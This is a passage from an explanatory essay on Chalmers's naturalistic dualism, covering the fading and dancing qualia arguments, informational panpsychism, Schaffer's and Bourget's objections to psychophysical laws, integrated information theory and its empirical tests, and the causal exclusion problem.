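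The principle also goes beyond the evidence of one's own case, where awareness and experience go together. Awareness might need some extra ingredient to produce experience. Chalmers imagines that it might do so only in Australians, or only within a hundred million miles of a star. He thinks that requiring living cells is as arbitrary as these silly suggestions. People add biology, he argues, because they feel that functions alone cannot amount to experience. But if the arguments against materialism are right, biology alone cannot amount to experience either. On his theory, a law of nature connects awareness to experience, so no extra ingredient is needed.

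If the principle is true, scientists can explain the structure of experience indirectly. They can work out which colours should look similar by studying how the visual system sorts light. But they cannot work out what red looks like, because two people's experiences could have the same pattern of similarities even if one saw red wherever the other saw green.

### Organizational invariance

A system's functional organization is its pattern of causes and effects, regardless of what the system is made of. Describing it means listing the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside signals. A description is fine-grained if it is detailed enough to determine everything the system can do. For a brain, Chalmers usually takes this to mean a neuron-by-neuron description.

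According to the principle of organizational invariance, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience. If silicon chips took over the roles of all your neurons, the resulting system would feel just what you feel. So would the system formed by Chalmers's crowd of tiny people with phones, if they took over the same roles. Block had used a similar case, in which the population of a country stands in for the neurons, to make the idea look absurd. Chalmers again replies that it is no more obvious how neurons could produce experience.

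Some critics worry that a system such as Bolivia's economy might have the right organization by accident. Chalmers replies that no economy would have it by luck. If a brain has a billion parts with ten states each, it has 10 to the power of a billion possible overall states, and a system that shares its organization must move reliably from each one to the right successor.

The principle does not guarantee that a silicon duplicate of a brain is possible. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, it would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only brain-like materials to have the right organization. The principle is meant as a law of nature, so it does not conflict with the zombie argument, which concerns what could exist if the laws of nature were different. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism, the view that experience depends entirely on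 functional organization but is something further than that organization.

### The fading qualia argument

In his best-known defence of the principle, Chalmers supposes that it is false and tries to derive something unbelievable. He presents this argument in the book and also defends the principle in a separate paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience.

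1. Suppose a silicon system has the same fine-grained organization as you but no experience. Chalmers calls it Robot.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal just as the neuron did. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so your organization and behaviour do not change.
3. They replace a second neuron, then a third, and so on. At the end every neuron is a chip, and the system is a copy of Robot.
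4. You had rich experience at the start, and the system has none at the end. So either experience vanished all at once at some point, or it faded along the way.
5. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron wiped out a whole field of experience. One could even run the procedure inside that neuron, so that a few molecules made the difference. No known basic law of nature has a jump like this in it.
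6. If it faded, there was a stage at which the person had only faint experience. Chalmers calls this person Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, just as you would. But he sees only a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble.
7. Joe is rational and paying attention, and nothing is wrong with his thinking, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe.
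8. So experience probably neither vanishes nor fades, and Robot is conscious after all.

The argument concerns what such a system would feel if it existed, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could perform the surgery. It does require that Joe's beliefs stay the same when his neurons are replaced. In a similar case that the philosopher John Searle had imagined, the patient realises in horror that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the horror would have to occur somewhere in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and it would be odd if the chips were having panicked thoughts of their own.

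The seventh step matters most. Some people are badly wrong about their experience, such as patients with blindness denial, who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is damaged and Joe's is not. This answers the example, but an opponent can still ask why good reasoning should guarantee accurate beliefs about experience. Every healthy person we know of has a brain made of neurons, so we have never seen whether beliefs still match experience when the material changes. On Chalmers's own theory, they match because of a law of nature, not logic, so someone who thinks biology matters could say that the law holds only for neurons.

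Chalmers admits that an opponent can accept the case of Joe without contradiction, but he claims that doing so makes the tie between mind and experience implausibly loose. If people as clear-headed as Joe can be so wrong about their experience, it is hard to see why we should trust our own beliefs about what we are feeling. This seems a real objection to accepting the case, though not a decisive one.

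Mogensen considers fading qualia the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, but thinks it can be resisted. Mogensen's reply relies on two assumptions, one of which is that consciousness is associated with vagueness. If there can be borderline cases of consciousness, as there are of baldness, there may be a stage in the surgery at which it is indeterminate whether anyone is having an experience. A patient at that stage would not clearly be a conscious person with false beliefs. Chalmers doubts that consciousness can be indeterminate in this way. Whether a man is bald depends on more basic facts about his hair, and the word "bald" is too imprecise to settle every case. If experience is itself basic, there are no more basic facts that the word "conscious" could describe imprecisely. But Chalmers's argument depends on his dualism, so it won't persuade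 a materialist.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument shows at most that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where you see red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines replacing your brain in ten stages. If you see red at the start and Robot sees blue at the end, then two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes would not be enough to get from red to blue. Surgeons could then install the silicon version of the relevant tenth of your brain as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. If they flipped the switch repeatedly while you looked at an apple, the colour you experienced would "dance" back and forth, but you would never notice, because both circuits do the same job.

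Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case, because the change is sudden and the person is looking straight at it. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument*, maintain that the argument fails and that the gap in it cannot be closed. Chalmers himself notes smaller gaps, since the thought experiment does not exclude very slight differences in colour, or differences at the edge of the visual field where the person is not attending. He thinks there is no good reason to believe that experience depends on the material only in those cases.

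### Information with two aspects

Neither coherence nor invariance looks like a basic law of nature. "Awareness" is a vague notion, and it would be strange if the deepest laws involved anything as complicated as the organization of a brain. Chalmers therefore suggests that something simpler, information, could explain both.

Chalmers borrows his idea of information from Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication. In Shannon's sense, there is information whenever one state occurs out of a range of possible states, and the information does not have to be about anything. An information space is that range of states together with the differences between them. Each state in a space of *n* states carries log₂ *n* bits, so a coin toss, with its two states of heads and tails, carries one bit, and picking one of four possibilities carries two.

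Physical things realise information spaces through their effects. A light switch can sit at countless slightly different angles, but the lamp is either on or off, so the switch has only two states when classified by its effect on the lamp. Chalmers quotes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's phrase "a difference that makes a difference". With a dimmer, each change of angle changes the brightness, so the space is a continuous line.

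Experiences also form information spaces, because they resemble and differ from one another in orderly ways. Colour experiences, for example, vary along three dimensions, which one can take to be red to green, yellow to blue, and white to black. Each has a position in this space, with pink lying between red and white.

Three kinds of cone cell in the eye respond to different ranges of wavelength, and the visual system converts their signals into values on three axes. Later brain processes depend on those values, for example when someone matches two fabrics or says that one is darker. The brain state behind the experience of a particular shade therefore has a position in a space with the same shape as the space of colour experiences.

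Chalmers suggests that this is no accident. According to his double-aspect principle, at least some information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect. When you see pink, the same information state is present in your visual cortex and in your experience. This would help explain why the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness. It also fits invariance, since a silicon duplicate of a brain would contain the same differences with the same effects, and therefore the same information.

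Chalmers came to the idea by asking why people say such puzzling things about consciousness. In a machine that perceives colours, the parts that control speech might receive only a position in colour space, and nothing about wavelengths or how its sensors work. Asked how red differs from green, the machine could say only that they are different and that it can just tell. Chalmers thinks this could explain why we call colours indescribable, without assuming that the machine feels anything. He reasons that if information accounts for what we say about experience, experience itself may also depend on information, whereas a materialist might conclude that nothing else needs explaining.

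An information space fixes how its states differ from each other, but not what any of them is like. So the principle doesn't explain why our three-dimensional space of colours looks the way it does, or why it could not have been inverted. Chalmers lists this among his open questions and wonders whether the theory would need further laws or constants to answer it.

### Is a thermostat conscious?

Information is everywhere, because wherever one thing affects another there are differences that make a difference. So if all information has a phenomenal aspect, experience is everywhere too. Chalmers applies this idea to a thermostat with three states, which turn on the heating, turn on the cooling or do nothing. Its information space therefore has three members, each carrying about 1.6 bits. On the unrestricted version of the double-aspect principle, each state comes with its own experience. Chalmers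 says these experiences would be simpler than seeing a field of solid black, white or grey, because they would lack the spread of a visual field. The thermostat would have three simple feelings that differ from one another but have no further structure, and it would have no thoughts or sense of itself.

He offers several reasons for taking this seriously. It seems hard to doubt that dogs, and even mice, have experiences. Fish and slugs have simpler perception and presumably simpler experience. Further down the scale, it is hard to find a point where experience should suddenly stop, and it would be arbitrary to say that a system with a certain number of parts is conscious but one with a single part fewer is not. Other known basic properties, such as mass, occur in simple things throughout the universe, so it would be odd if experience were basic but appeared only late, in a few complicated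 systems.

Many people will object that we understand thermostats completely and have found no experience in them. Chalmers replies that we would not find any in a brain either, however well we understood it. Given his dualism, this shows that our failure to find experience in a thermostat is not evidence that it has none, but his reply gives us no evidence that it has any.

The unrestricted view has stranger consequences than conscious thermostats. Compact-disc players and single neurons would have experiences. The processing in your brain that you call unconscious would be conscious too, though the experience would belong to a subject other than you. Your brain also contains many information spaces that differ only slightly from the one behind your own experience. Each of them might have its own experience, so your head would contain many subjects almost identical to you. Chalmers finds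 this harder to accept than a conscious thermostat.

The alternative is to restrict the principle so that only certain information comes with experience. Direct availability for controlling behaviour would pick out roughly the right information in human beings, but it is too vague for a basic law. Chalmers considers requiring that the information be amplified, so that it has large effects, or counting only certain kinds of causation, but he does not settle on either. He suspects that there is some restriction, and that thermostats might meet it anyway. Integrated information theory, a later and more precise proposal, includes a restriction of this general sort.

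The unrestricted view also fits poorly with the principle of structural coherence. In defending that principle, Chalmers argues that we should not believe in experience without awareness, such as an electron with the inner life of Proust, because we could never have any evidence of it. But an electron with a very simple inner life would be just as impossible to detect. He can say that the concept of awareness becomes too unclear to apply to such simple things, but then the principle does not help us decide whether they have experiences.

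If even electrons have experiences, the theory is a kind of panpsychism. Chalmers accepts that description but is wary of the word. He thinks having a simple experience falls well short of having a mind, and that a rock as a whole does not have experiences, although it may contain systems that do. He also doesn't want to imply that human experience is just a sum of tiny ones.

Chalmers also considers a view closer to panpsychism. Physicists describe mass by its possible values and its effects on other things, but do not say what it is in itself. Chalmers suggests that its inner nature might be phenomenal or protophenomenal. In his words, "Experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside." On this view, a form of Russellian monism, experience would be the inner nature of matter rather than an extra feature connected to it by laws. Experience might then have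 a role in causing things, which is hard to explain on the plainer version of his dualism. But it is hard to see how the experiences of particles could combine into the experience of a person. Chalmers does not commit to this view, and if the problem has no solution, he is willing to return to physical and phenomenal properties linked only by laws.

### How firmly he held each principle

In the 1995 article, Chalmers expected coherence and invariance to be part of any satisfactory theory of consciousness. In the book, he allowed that coherence might have exceptions in borderline cases, because "awareness" has no exact definition. He thought the replacement arguments made invariance by far the most plausible hypothesis but did not prove it.

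Chalmers was much less sure about information. In the article he called the double-aspect principle "more of an idea than a theory". In the book he wrote that the key to a fundamental theory probably lies elsewhere, and that the idea was too vague to predict what anyone would experience. He was much more confident of naturalistic dualism than of panpsychism. A reader can therefore reject conscious thermostats, and the whole informational proposal, and still accept the central claim that experience is basic and obeys laws.

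In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the article and modestly credited it with a catchy name for the problem, a small reworking of familiar points and "a specific approach to dealing with them". He later made a fuller case for panpsychism, with an argument that starts from the inner nature of matter and does not need the claim that all information is accompanied by experience.

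## Are laws linking brains to experience like other laws of nature?

J. J. C. Smart, who helped to found the identity theory, rejected the comparison with electromagnetism in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), more than thirty years before Chalmers made it. Smart expected physicists to keep discovering new kinds of basic laws, but he expected those laws to concern simple things, such as whatever particles physicists then took to be the smallest. A basic law about sensations would have to connect something simple with an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, which together work like a very complicated thermostat. He wrote that such laws would be "like nothing so far known in science".

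Smart's main reason for resisting dualism was Occam's razor, the advice not to believe in more things than we need. Biologists increasingly explain organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, and he could not believe that sensations were the one exception. Saying that sensations correlate with brain processes does not help the dualist, because a correlation requires two things, so sensations would still be something extra. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself. Smart proposed instead that a sensation is a brain process, just as lightning is an electrical discharge.

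Smart admitted that these remarks were largely "a confession of faith", and spent the rest of the article answering objections to his view. William Lycan observes in *Giving Dualism its Due* that arguments for materialism are few, and that earlier materialists such as Gilbert Ryle and Ullin Place gave none. Smart's two complaints, that dualism is too complicated and that its laws are the wrong sort, therefore matter a good deal to the case against dualism.

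### Does simplicity count against dualism?

Gertler says materialism might be simpler in two ways, by needing fewer basic kinds of thing and by needing fewer basic laws. She replies that simplicity helps us choose only between theories that fit the data equally well. If the arguments about Mary and the zombies work, materialists have left out some of the data, namely what we learn by attending to our own experiences.

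A materialist can instead treat the gain in simplicity as a reason to distrust the supposed data. Gertler answers that nobody has justified giving simplicity this authority. Scientists prefer simple theories, and their theories predict well, but a theory can predict well without being true. According to an argument she takes from Michael Huemer, we infer that successful theories are true because their truth is the simplest explanation of their success. So the record of science cannot show that simplicity is a guide to truth unless we already assume that it is.

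This is a good reply to anyone who thinks simplicity settles the matter, but a naturalistic dualist can make only limited use of it. Chalmers needs simplicity to rule out the theory that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years, and he says its role in science "cannot be overstated". If simplicity were no guide to truth, he would lose his main reason for preferring his laws to absurd ones that fit the same evidence. Dualists have a stronger position if they accept that simplicity counts but argue that materialism fails to fit the data. The amount of complexity their laws would add then matters.

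### What goes in the physical slot?

Jonathan Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, develops Smart's complaint into an argument. He does not object to experiences appearing in basic laws, which would beg the question against the dualist. His objection concerns the physical side. He writes a psychophysical law in this form:

**It is a basic law that, for every x, if x is in physical state P, then x has experience E.**

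The dualist has to specify P, and Schaffer sets two conditions. P must be simple and unified enough to appear in a basic law. It must also match the human case, because human experiences are the ones we know to go with physical states, and the laws are supposed to explain why they do. He calls the difficulty of meeting both conditions the problem of the physical correlate.

For pain, the stock philosophical example of P is the firing of C-fibres, although these nerve fibres lie mostly outside the brain and people can feel pain without them, for instance in a missing limb. If we suppose that they fire whenever a person is in pain, this candidate matches the human case. But "C-fibre firing" describes a large biological structure, and basic laws do not mention such structures.

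Schaffer supports this with a case from quantum mechanics. In John von Neumann's version of the theory, a system evolves by one rule until someone measures it and by another when they do. Critics such as the physicist John Bell replied that "measurement" has no place in a basic law. One problem is that the word is vague, but Schaffer thinks it would be out of place even if it were exact, because a measurement is a complicated event made of simpler ones. The same objection would apply to a proposal that the rule changes whenever a visual cortex becomes active.

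Perhaps the dualist can replace the biological term with a list of the particle arrangements that could make it true. P then becomes "arrangement 1, or arrangement 2, or arrangement 3", and so on. The list uses only the vocabulary of physics, but it is enormous, and its items do not form a unified physical kind. Even among human beings, a great many different arrangements must have accompanied pain. Jaegwon Kim objects that evidence about one item on such a list is not evidence about the others. If we learned that arrangement 1 produces pain, we would have no reason to expect the same of a quite different arrangement 2.

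A law linking matter to experience could be simple if it applied to single particles. For example, the law could be that anything with one unit of negative charge, such as an electron, is in pain. But this law would not explain human pain. A person contains many electrons, but having a headache is not the same as having an electron's charge.

Information is the most promising candidate for a property that basic laws could link to experience. Chalmers turned to it because he doubted, as Smart did, that there are basic laws about anything as complicated as a brain. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that physical reality is built from bits, the answers to yes-or-no questions. If he was right, informational properties could appear in basic laws. Yet the informational states that go with human experiences would be complicated patterns of very many bits, roughly as a brain is a complicated arrangement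 of very many particles. William Seager, whom Schaffer quotes, compares laws of this general kind to declaring that "being a telephone" is a fundamental feature of the world.

### Four ways out, and what they cost

Schaffer sees four ways for the dualist to respond. The most direct is to deny that basic laws must concern simple things. Chalmers could do this, since he has said that psychophysical laws may be quite different in kind from those of physics. But the comparison with Maxwell was meant to reassure us that such laws are ordinary science, and it becomes weaker the more unusual the laws are.

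Another option is to say that particles have experiences, under laws like the one about charge, and then add principles by which these small experiences make up human ones. If these principles are laws of nature, they have the same defect as before, since they must link simple things to something as complicated as a human mind. If they are stronger than laws, so that the small experiences necessitate the large one, a materialist can ask why brain states could not necessitate experiences in the same way.

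The dualist could also split the long list into separate laws, one for each particle arrangement. Each law would then be acceptable on its own. But there would be a vast number of them, and it would be a coincidence that they all produce the same experience, since nothing would unify arrangements 1 and 2 except that pain follows both.

The last route combines Wheeler's informational physics with a theory that identifies the informational pattern behind each experience. It requires two speculative theories instead of one, and the dualist would still have to show that the pattern is simple enough for a basic law.

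Schaffer himself concludes that we should stop thinking of the link as a law. The basic laws of physics describe how the whole world changes over time, whereas the link between brain and pain concerns one middle-sized thing at one moment, as does the link between an organism's chemistry and its being alive. He suggests that the brain state *grounds* the pain, meaning that the pain exists in virtue of the brain state and is not basic. This is a form of materialism, and complicated states on the physical side of the link are not a problem for it.

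The link between brain states and experience resembles the links in chemistry only in form, since dualists deny that anyone could deduce pain from a brain state. Gabriel Rabin (2019) argues in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?* that some explanatory gap between consciousness and the physical remains even if Schaffer's picture of grounding is right.

The weakest point in the argument against the dualist's laws is its ban on complicated properties in basic laws, which Schaffer himself qualifies. Acceleration is not basic, since it is the rate of change of the rate of change of position, yet it appears in Newton's law F = ma. Schaffer allows derived quantities into basic laws if they have exact definitions and make the laws much simpler. A dualist could therefore look for an exactly defined quantity that picks out the brain states that go with experience. This quantity would have to be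 much more like acceleration than like a complicated property such as being a telephone.

### The T-shirt problem

Even if each law were acceptable on its own, there might be too many of them. Chalmers hoped the laws would fit on a T-shirt, and critics object that they might not. Schaffer treats this objection separately from the problem of the physical correlate because it concerns the whole collection of laws. He says a compact set of laws would need compact ways of describing all experiences and the physical states that go with them, and a compact rule leading from one to the other.

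Laws linking brains to experience would need a common scheme for ordering every sort of experience, and such a scheme is hard to find. Colours can be ordered, and so can musical pitches. But the philosopher Robert Adams asked whether the taste of anise might lie somewhere between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulphide, and answered that it surely does not.

David Bourget, who is sympathetic to dualism, thinks there is evidence against any compact rule linking brain states to experiences. In *Anomalous Dualism* (2017), he stresses that correlations can be perfect without being systematic. An English–Hungarian dictionary pairs words reliably, but no formula turns an English word into its translation. Neuroscientists have found some local order, most clearly in colour. Elsewhere, he says, a graph of the known correlations would be erratic, and the lack of a general pattern has become more striking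 with more data.

Bourget also shows how a rule can look general without being so. Some philosophers hold that to experience a quality is to represent it in a certain way. Suppose that the brain represents a quality by standing in some physical relation R to it, such as reliably detecting it. Then we seem to have one short law for everything:

**A person experiences Q just when the person stands in R to Q.**

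Now apply it to a ripe tomato. In physical terms, the quality that the brain detects is the tendency to reflect light of about 650 nanometres. The law yields "the person experiences the tendency to reflect light of about 650 nanometres", which does not describe what seeing red is like. We supply the word "red" ourselves, because we already know how tomatoes look. A real psychophysical law would need a function *f* that turns physical descriptions into descriptions of felt qualities:

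**A person experiences *f*(Q) just when the person stands in R to Q.**

Bourget knows of no proposal for *f*, and concludes that dualists should consider giving up exact laws. In his deliberately crude illustration, each physical property is paired at random with an experience when the property first occurs in the universe, and the pair stays together from then on. That would explain why the correlations are reliable but patternless. Schaffer replies that something has to keep the pairs together, and that it is unclear what could if no law does.

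The argument from missing patterns seems weaker than Bourget suggests. Researchers have studied the neural basis of experience intensively only since about 1990, and we would expect the data to look disordered until someone found the right quantities to measure. Astronomers had long tables of planetary positions before Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses. But the lack of even a candidate for *f* is a serious gap, because no amount of data about brains would fill it.

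### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, is the best-known attempt to state such a law mathematically. Tononi starts from two features of experience. Each experience is specific, because it differs from countless others a person could have had, and unified, because nobody sees the left half of a scene separately from the right. He then asks what a physical system would need to have matching features.

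A camera sensor with a million light detectors can be in an enormous number of states, so it is specific. But each detector works independently, and cutting the sensor in half would not affect either half. The theory's central quantity, Φ ("phi"), is meant to capture the integration that the sensor lacks. Roughly, it measures how much information the state of a whole system provides about its past beyond what its parts provide separately.

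Two switches, A and B, are enough to illustrate a simplified form of the definition that Tononi and David Balduzzi gave in 2008. Each switch is on or off. At every tick of a clock, each takes the state the other just had.

1. Suppose that A is now on and B is off. A tick ago the pair could have been in any of four states.
2. Given the rule, only one of them is possible: A was off and B was on. Narrowing four equally likely states to one is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
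3. Now cut the connection, so that each switch receives random signals in place of the other's state. A's present state no longer depends on anything within A, so it settles nothing about A's past. The same goes for B.
4. So Φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

If each switch instead copied its own last state, the pair's present state would still give 2 bits of information about its past. But each switch alone would give 1 bit, so Φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. According to the theory, these switches do not form a single conscious thing. Later versions also count information about the future and measure the differences in another way. This changes the numbers, but the first pair still scores above zero and the second does not.

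Calculating Φ for a larger system requires trying every way of dividing it and using the division that loses the least information. The theory then adds a rule that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Chalmers's informational principle lacked this restriction, which prevents a head from containing many nearly identical subjects. In the theory, Φ gives the amount of consciousness, and the character of that consciousness corresponds to a geometrical shape calculated from the relations among the system's parts.

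The theory does explain why people with severe damage to the cerebellum remain conscious, even though the cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Tononi argues that its circuits work largely independently of one another, so its Φ is low.

The theory also ascribes experience to very simple devices, because nothing in the definition of Φ requires a brain, a body or a useful function. The first pair of switches qualifies, as long as it does not belong to a system with higher Φ. Tononi and Christof Koch accepted in 2015 that a suitably wired light detector would have a minimal degree of experience. In *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described devices that do only a simple error-checking calculation and yet could have far more Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that a plain grid of logic gates could be conscious,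 and argued that intuition is a poor guide in such cases.

Φ has the exact definition that a basic law would need, but it is much less simple than acceleration, because calculating it means comparing a system with every divided version of itself. Schaffer illustrates the problem with a toy law that says anything with a pyramid-shaped structure is in pain. He thinks "pyramid-shaped structure" no more belongs in a basic law than "C-fibre firing" does. Integrated information theory also doesn't supply Bourget's function *f*, because Mary could calculate the shape that goes with seeing red and still not know what red looks like.

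### Can anyone test it?

No one can measure Φ in a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and there are 2³⁰¹ − 1 ways of dividing them into two groups, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, gave people's brains a magnetic pulse and measured how complex the electrical response was. The response was more complex in people who were awake than in people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. The result fits the theory, but supporters of other theories could also have expected it.

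Even with unlimited computing power, a problem of principle would remain. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, point out that for any network with feedback loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the current theory, the network without loops has no Φ and so no experience, yet it would give the same reports. No experiment based on reports could therefore show that the theory is right about the difference. A supporter can reasonably answer that we should first test the theory on healthy human beings, whose reports we already trust, and then apply it elsewhere, but this makes the claims about grids and light detectors extrapolations that nobody can check.

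The most ambitious test so far used human subjects in this way. *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on their predictions before anyone collects the data. It tested integrated information theory against a version of Baars's global workspace theory in which the front of the brain helps to broadcast information. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients.

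| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Predicted the back of the cortex; confirmed | Predicted the front as well; partly confirmed, since the front held the kind of picture but little about some other features |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Predicted activity at the back for as long as it lasts; confirmed | Predicted a burst at the start and another at the end; the burst at the end was mostly missing |
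| Which areas work in step? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex; not found | Predicted brief synchrony between front and back; some evidence found |

Both theories therefore failed on a point their supporters had agreed was important. But the failures bear only indirectly on the central claim of integrated information theory. Its supporters predicted lasting synchrony because they think the back of the cortex has wiring that produces high Φ. They could give up that anatomical assumption and still claim that consciousness is integrated information.

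The consortium had announced its first results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading and well-tested theory, and said the experiment had not tested the core of the theory. They also thought the theory's implications, such as conscious grids of inactive logic gates, called for much stronger evidence. *Nature Neuroscience* published a later version of the criticism in 2025, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or Pseudo-Consciousness?* They attributed the dispute to a clash between an approach that starts from what the brain does and their own, which starts from experience. Chalmers, who has doubts about the theory himself, compared the word "pseudoscience" to dropping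 a nuclear bomb in a regional dispute.

The critics are right that the theory's central claim has not been tested directly, and perhaps cannot be. But "pseudoscience" still seems too strong a label, because the theory's supporters agreed in advance on what would count against them and then saw one of their predictions fail in public. Strange implications do not make a theory pseudoscientific either.

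### Why the tests leave dualism and materialism level

Even if the theory passed every test, a property dualist could treat the match between shapes and experiences as a basic law, just as they could with a perfect match between pain and a pattern of neural activity. Tononi holds that the experience is identical to the structure that the shape describes, and a materialist like Schaffer could say that the structure grounds the experience.

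The results could still affect the argument indirectly, by showing how brain states and experiences match up. A short, exact rule covering every sort of experience would answer the T-shirt problem and make Smart's complaint look like a lack of imagination. If the correlations stayed patternless after another century of work, belief in basic laws would be harder to defend. But Schaffer admits that his own materialism would suffer too, because he thinks grounding also follows general principles, which ought to be compact. He suggests that materialists who identify experiences with brain states may have the advantage, since nature may just contain many separate identities.

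A dualist who holds that experience affects matter has to expect some physical events to differ from what we would predict from the known physical causes. Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have explored a theory of this kind, which gives Φ a role in quantum mechanics.

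## Can non-physical experience affect the body without breaking physics?

We ordinarily assume that people who burn a finger say "ouch" and look for a painkiller because the burn hurts. Causal closure threatens that assumption if the pain is not physical, as property dualists say. Jaegwon Kim gave the problem its modern form in 1989, and Gertler reports that both dualists and materialists regard it as the most serious challenge to dualism.

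### The exclusion argument

Gertler uses a version by David Papineau, which comes to this:

1. Some experiences cause physical events, such as saying "ouch".
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is causal closure.
3. The events that experiences cause do not always have two separate causes, each sufficient alone.
4. So the experiences that cause physical events are themselves physical.

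If brain activity is enough to produce the word "ouch", the pain seems to play no part in causing the word, unless the pain is that brain activity. The argument needs premise 3 because an event can have more causes than it requires, which philosophers call overdetermination. Gertler's example is a sleeper with two alarms that ring at once. Either alone would have woken the sleeper, and adding the second did not stop the first from ringing.

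Many materialists find this conclusion too strong, because if pain is identical to one kind of human brain activity, a creature with a different sort of brain cannot feel pain. Most materialists therefore say that brain states necessitate experiences without being identical to them. Kim argued that the exclusion argument also threatens this view.

A dualist has to deny one of the three premises, and each denial has its own name.

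| View | What it denies | What the pain does | Does known physics have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | That experiences cause physical events | Nothing physical | No |
| Overdetermination | That behaviour does not routinely have two sufficient causes | Moves the hand, though brain activity would have moved it anyway | No |
| Interactionism | Causal closure | Makes a difference that physical causes alone would not make | Yes, or it must contain a gap that experience can fill |

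Interactionism may conflict with physics, but that does not make it supernatural. An irreducible pain counts as natural by Chalmers's standard because it follows laws, while Carrier's standard makes it supernatural because it is irreducible. Both classifications stay the same if the pain has lawful effects on matter. Only a lawless influence, such as a mind moving atoms however it pleased, would make the pain supernatural by Chalmers's standard.

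Overdetermination is the least popular of the three. Gertler calls it a pervasive redundancy in nature and finds it unappealing. A dualist can fairly reply that it involves no coincidence, because a psychophysical law ensures that the pain occurs whenever the brain activity does. But the pain is still redundant, because without it the hand would have moved at the same moment and the person would still have said "ouch". Overdetermination therefore offers very little to a dualist who wants pain to matter.

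### Epiphenomenalism and talk about experience

Epiphenomenalists hold that brain activity causes pain but that pain causes nothing physical. Physicists could never find evidence against this view, because it changes none of their predictions. It also adds no influence on matter that anyone could call supernatural. But it has the strange consequence that nature would have run the same course if nobody had ever felt anything, as G. F. Stout objected in 1931 (Kirk, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

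That course includes everything people say about experience. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers describes a zombie twin who spends long hours at a computer writing about the mysteries of consciousness, professes a love of deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. The twin has no experience, so the physical processes he shares with Chalmers must explain what he writes, and they explain what Chalmers writes too. Chalmers calls this situation "at once delightful and disturbing", but not obviously fatal.

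In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that if consciousness has no physical effects, it cannot be what makes philosophers write about it, and he thinks this is fatal to Chalmers's view. He traces the causes of a philosopher's keystrokes back through muscles, nerves and motor cortex to the inner speech in which the philosopher first thought about consciousness. A zombie, a physical duplicate without consciousness, would type the same words from the same causes. So on Chalmers's view, the part of Chalmers that writes books is a closed physical system that would produce the sentence "I am conscious" whether or not it was true. If the sentence is true in our world, Yudkowsky says, that is "a separate and additional miracle".

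He also tells a story about aliens who leave a black box as a gift. The box does nothing when its owner pokes it, so the owner decides that it has no effects, even though the owner can see it and feel its weight. The aliens also left a box in the living room that really has no effects, and the owner doesn't know it is there. Consciousness seems to be like the first box, since people can concentrate on their own awareness and then say "I am aware that I am aware".

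In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that the zombie thought experiment undermines the case for dualism. An introspecting zombie would report just what we report. So unless our thoughts have nothing to do with our brains, he says, the thought experiment should make us think that introspection is unreliable about experience. But introspection was the reason for doubting materialism in the first place.

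Chalmers accepts that if experience has no effects, it does not cause his belief that he has it, but he denies that it must cause the belief to justify it. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he writes that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs". Philosophers call this direct relation to one's own experience acquaintance. We know about most things through their effects. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from its pull on Uranus, and they would have had no reason to believe in a planet with no effects. Nobody infers their own headache this way. In his 1997 reply to critics, Chalmers says that we do not postulate experience to explain other things, because it is one of the things we have to explain. A zombie has no experience to be acquainted with, so its evidence is worse than ours even though its brain is the same.

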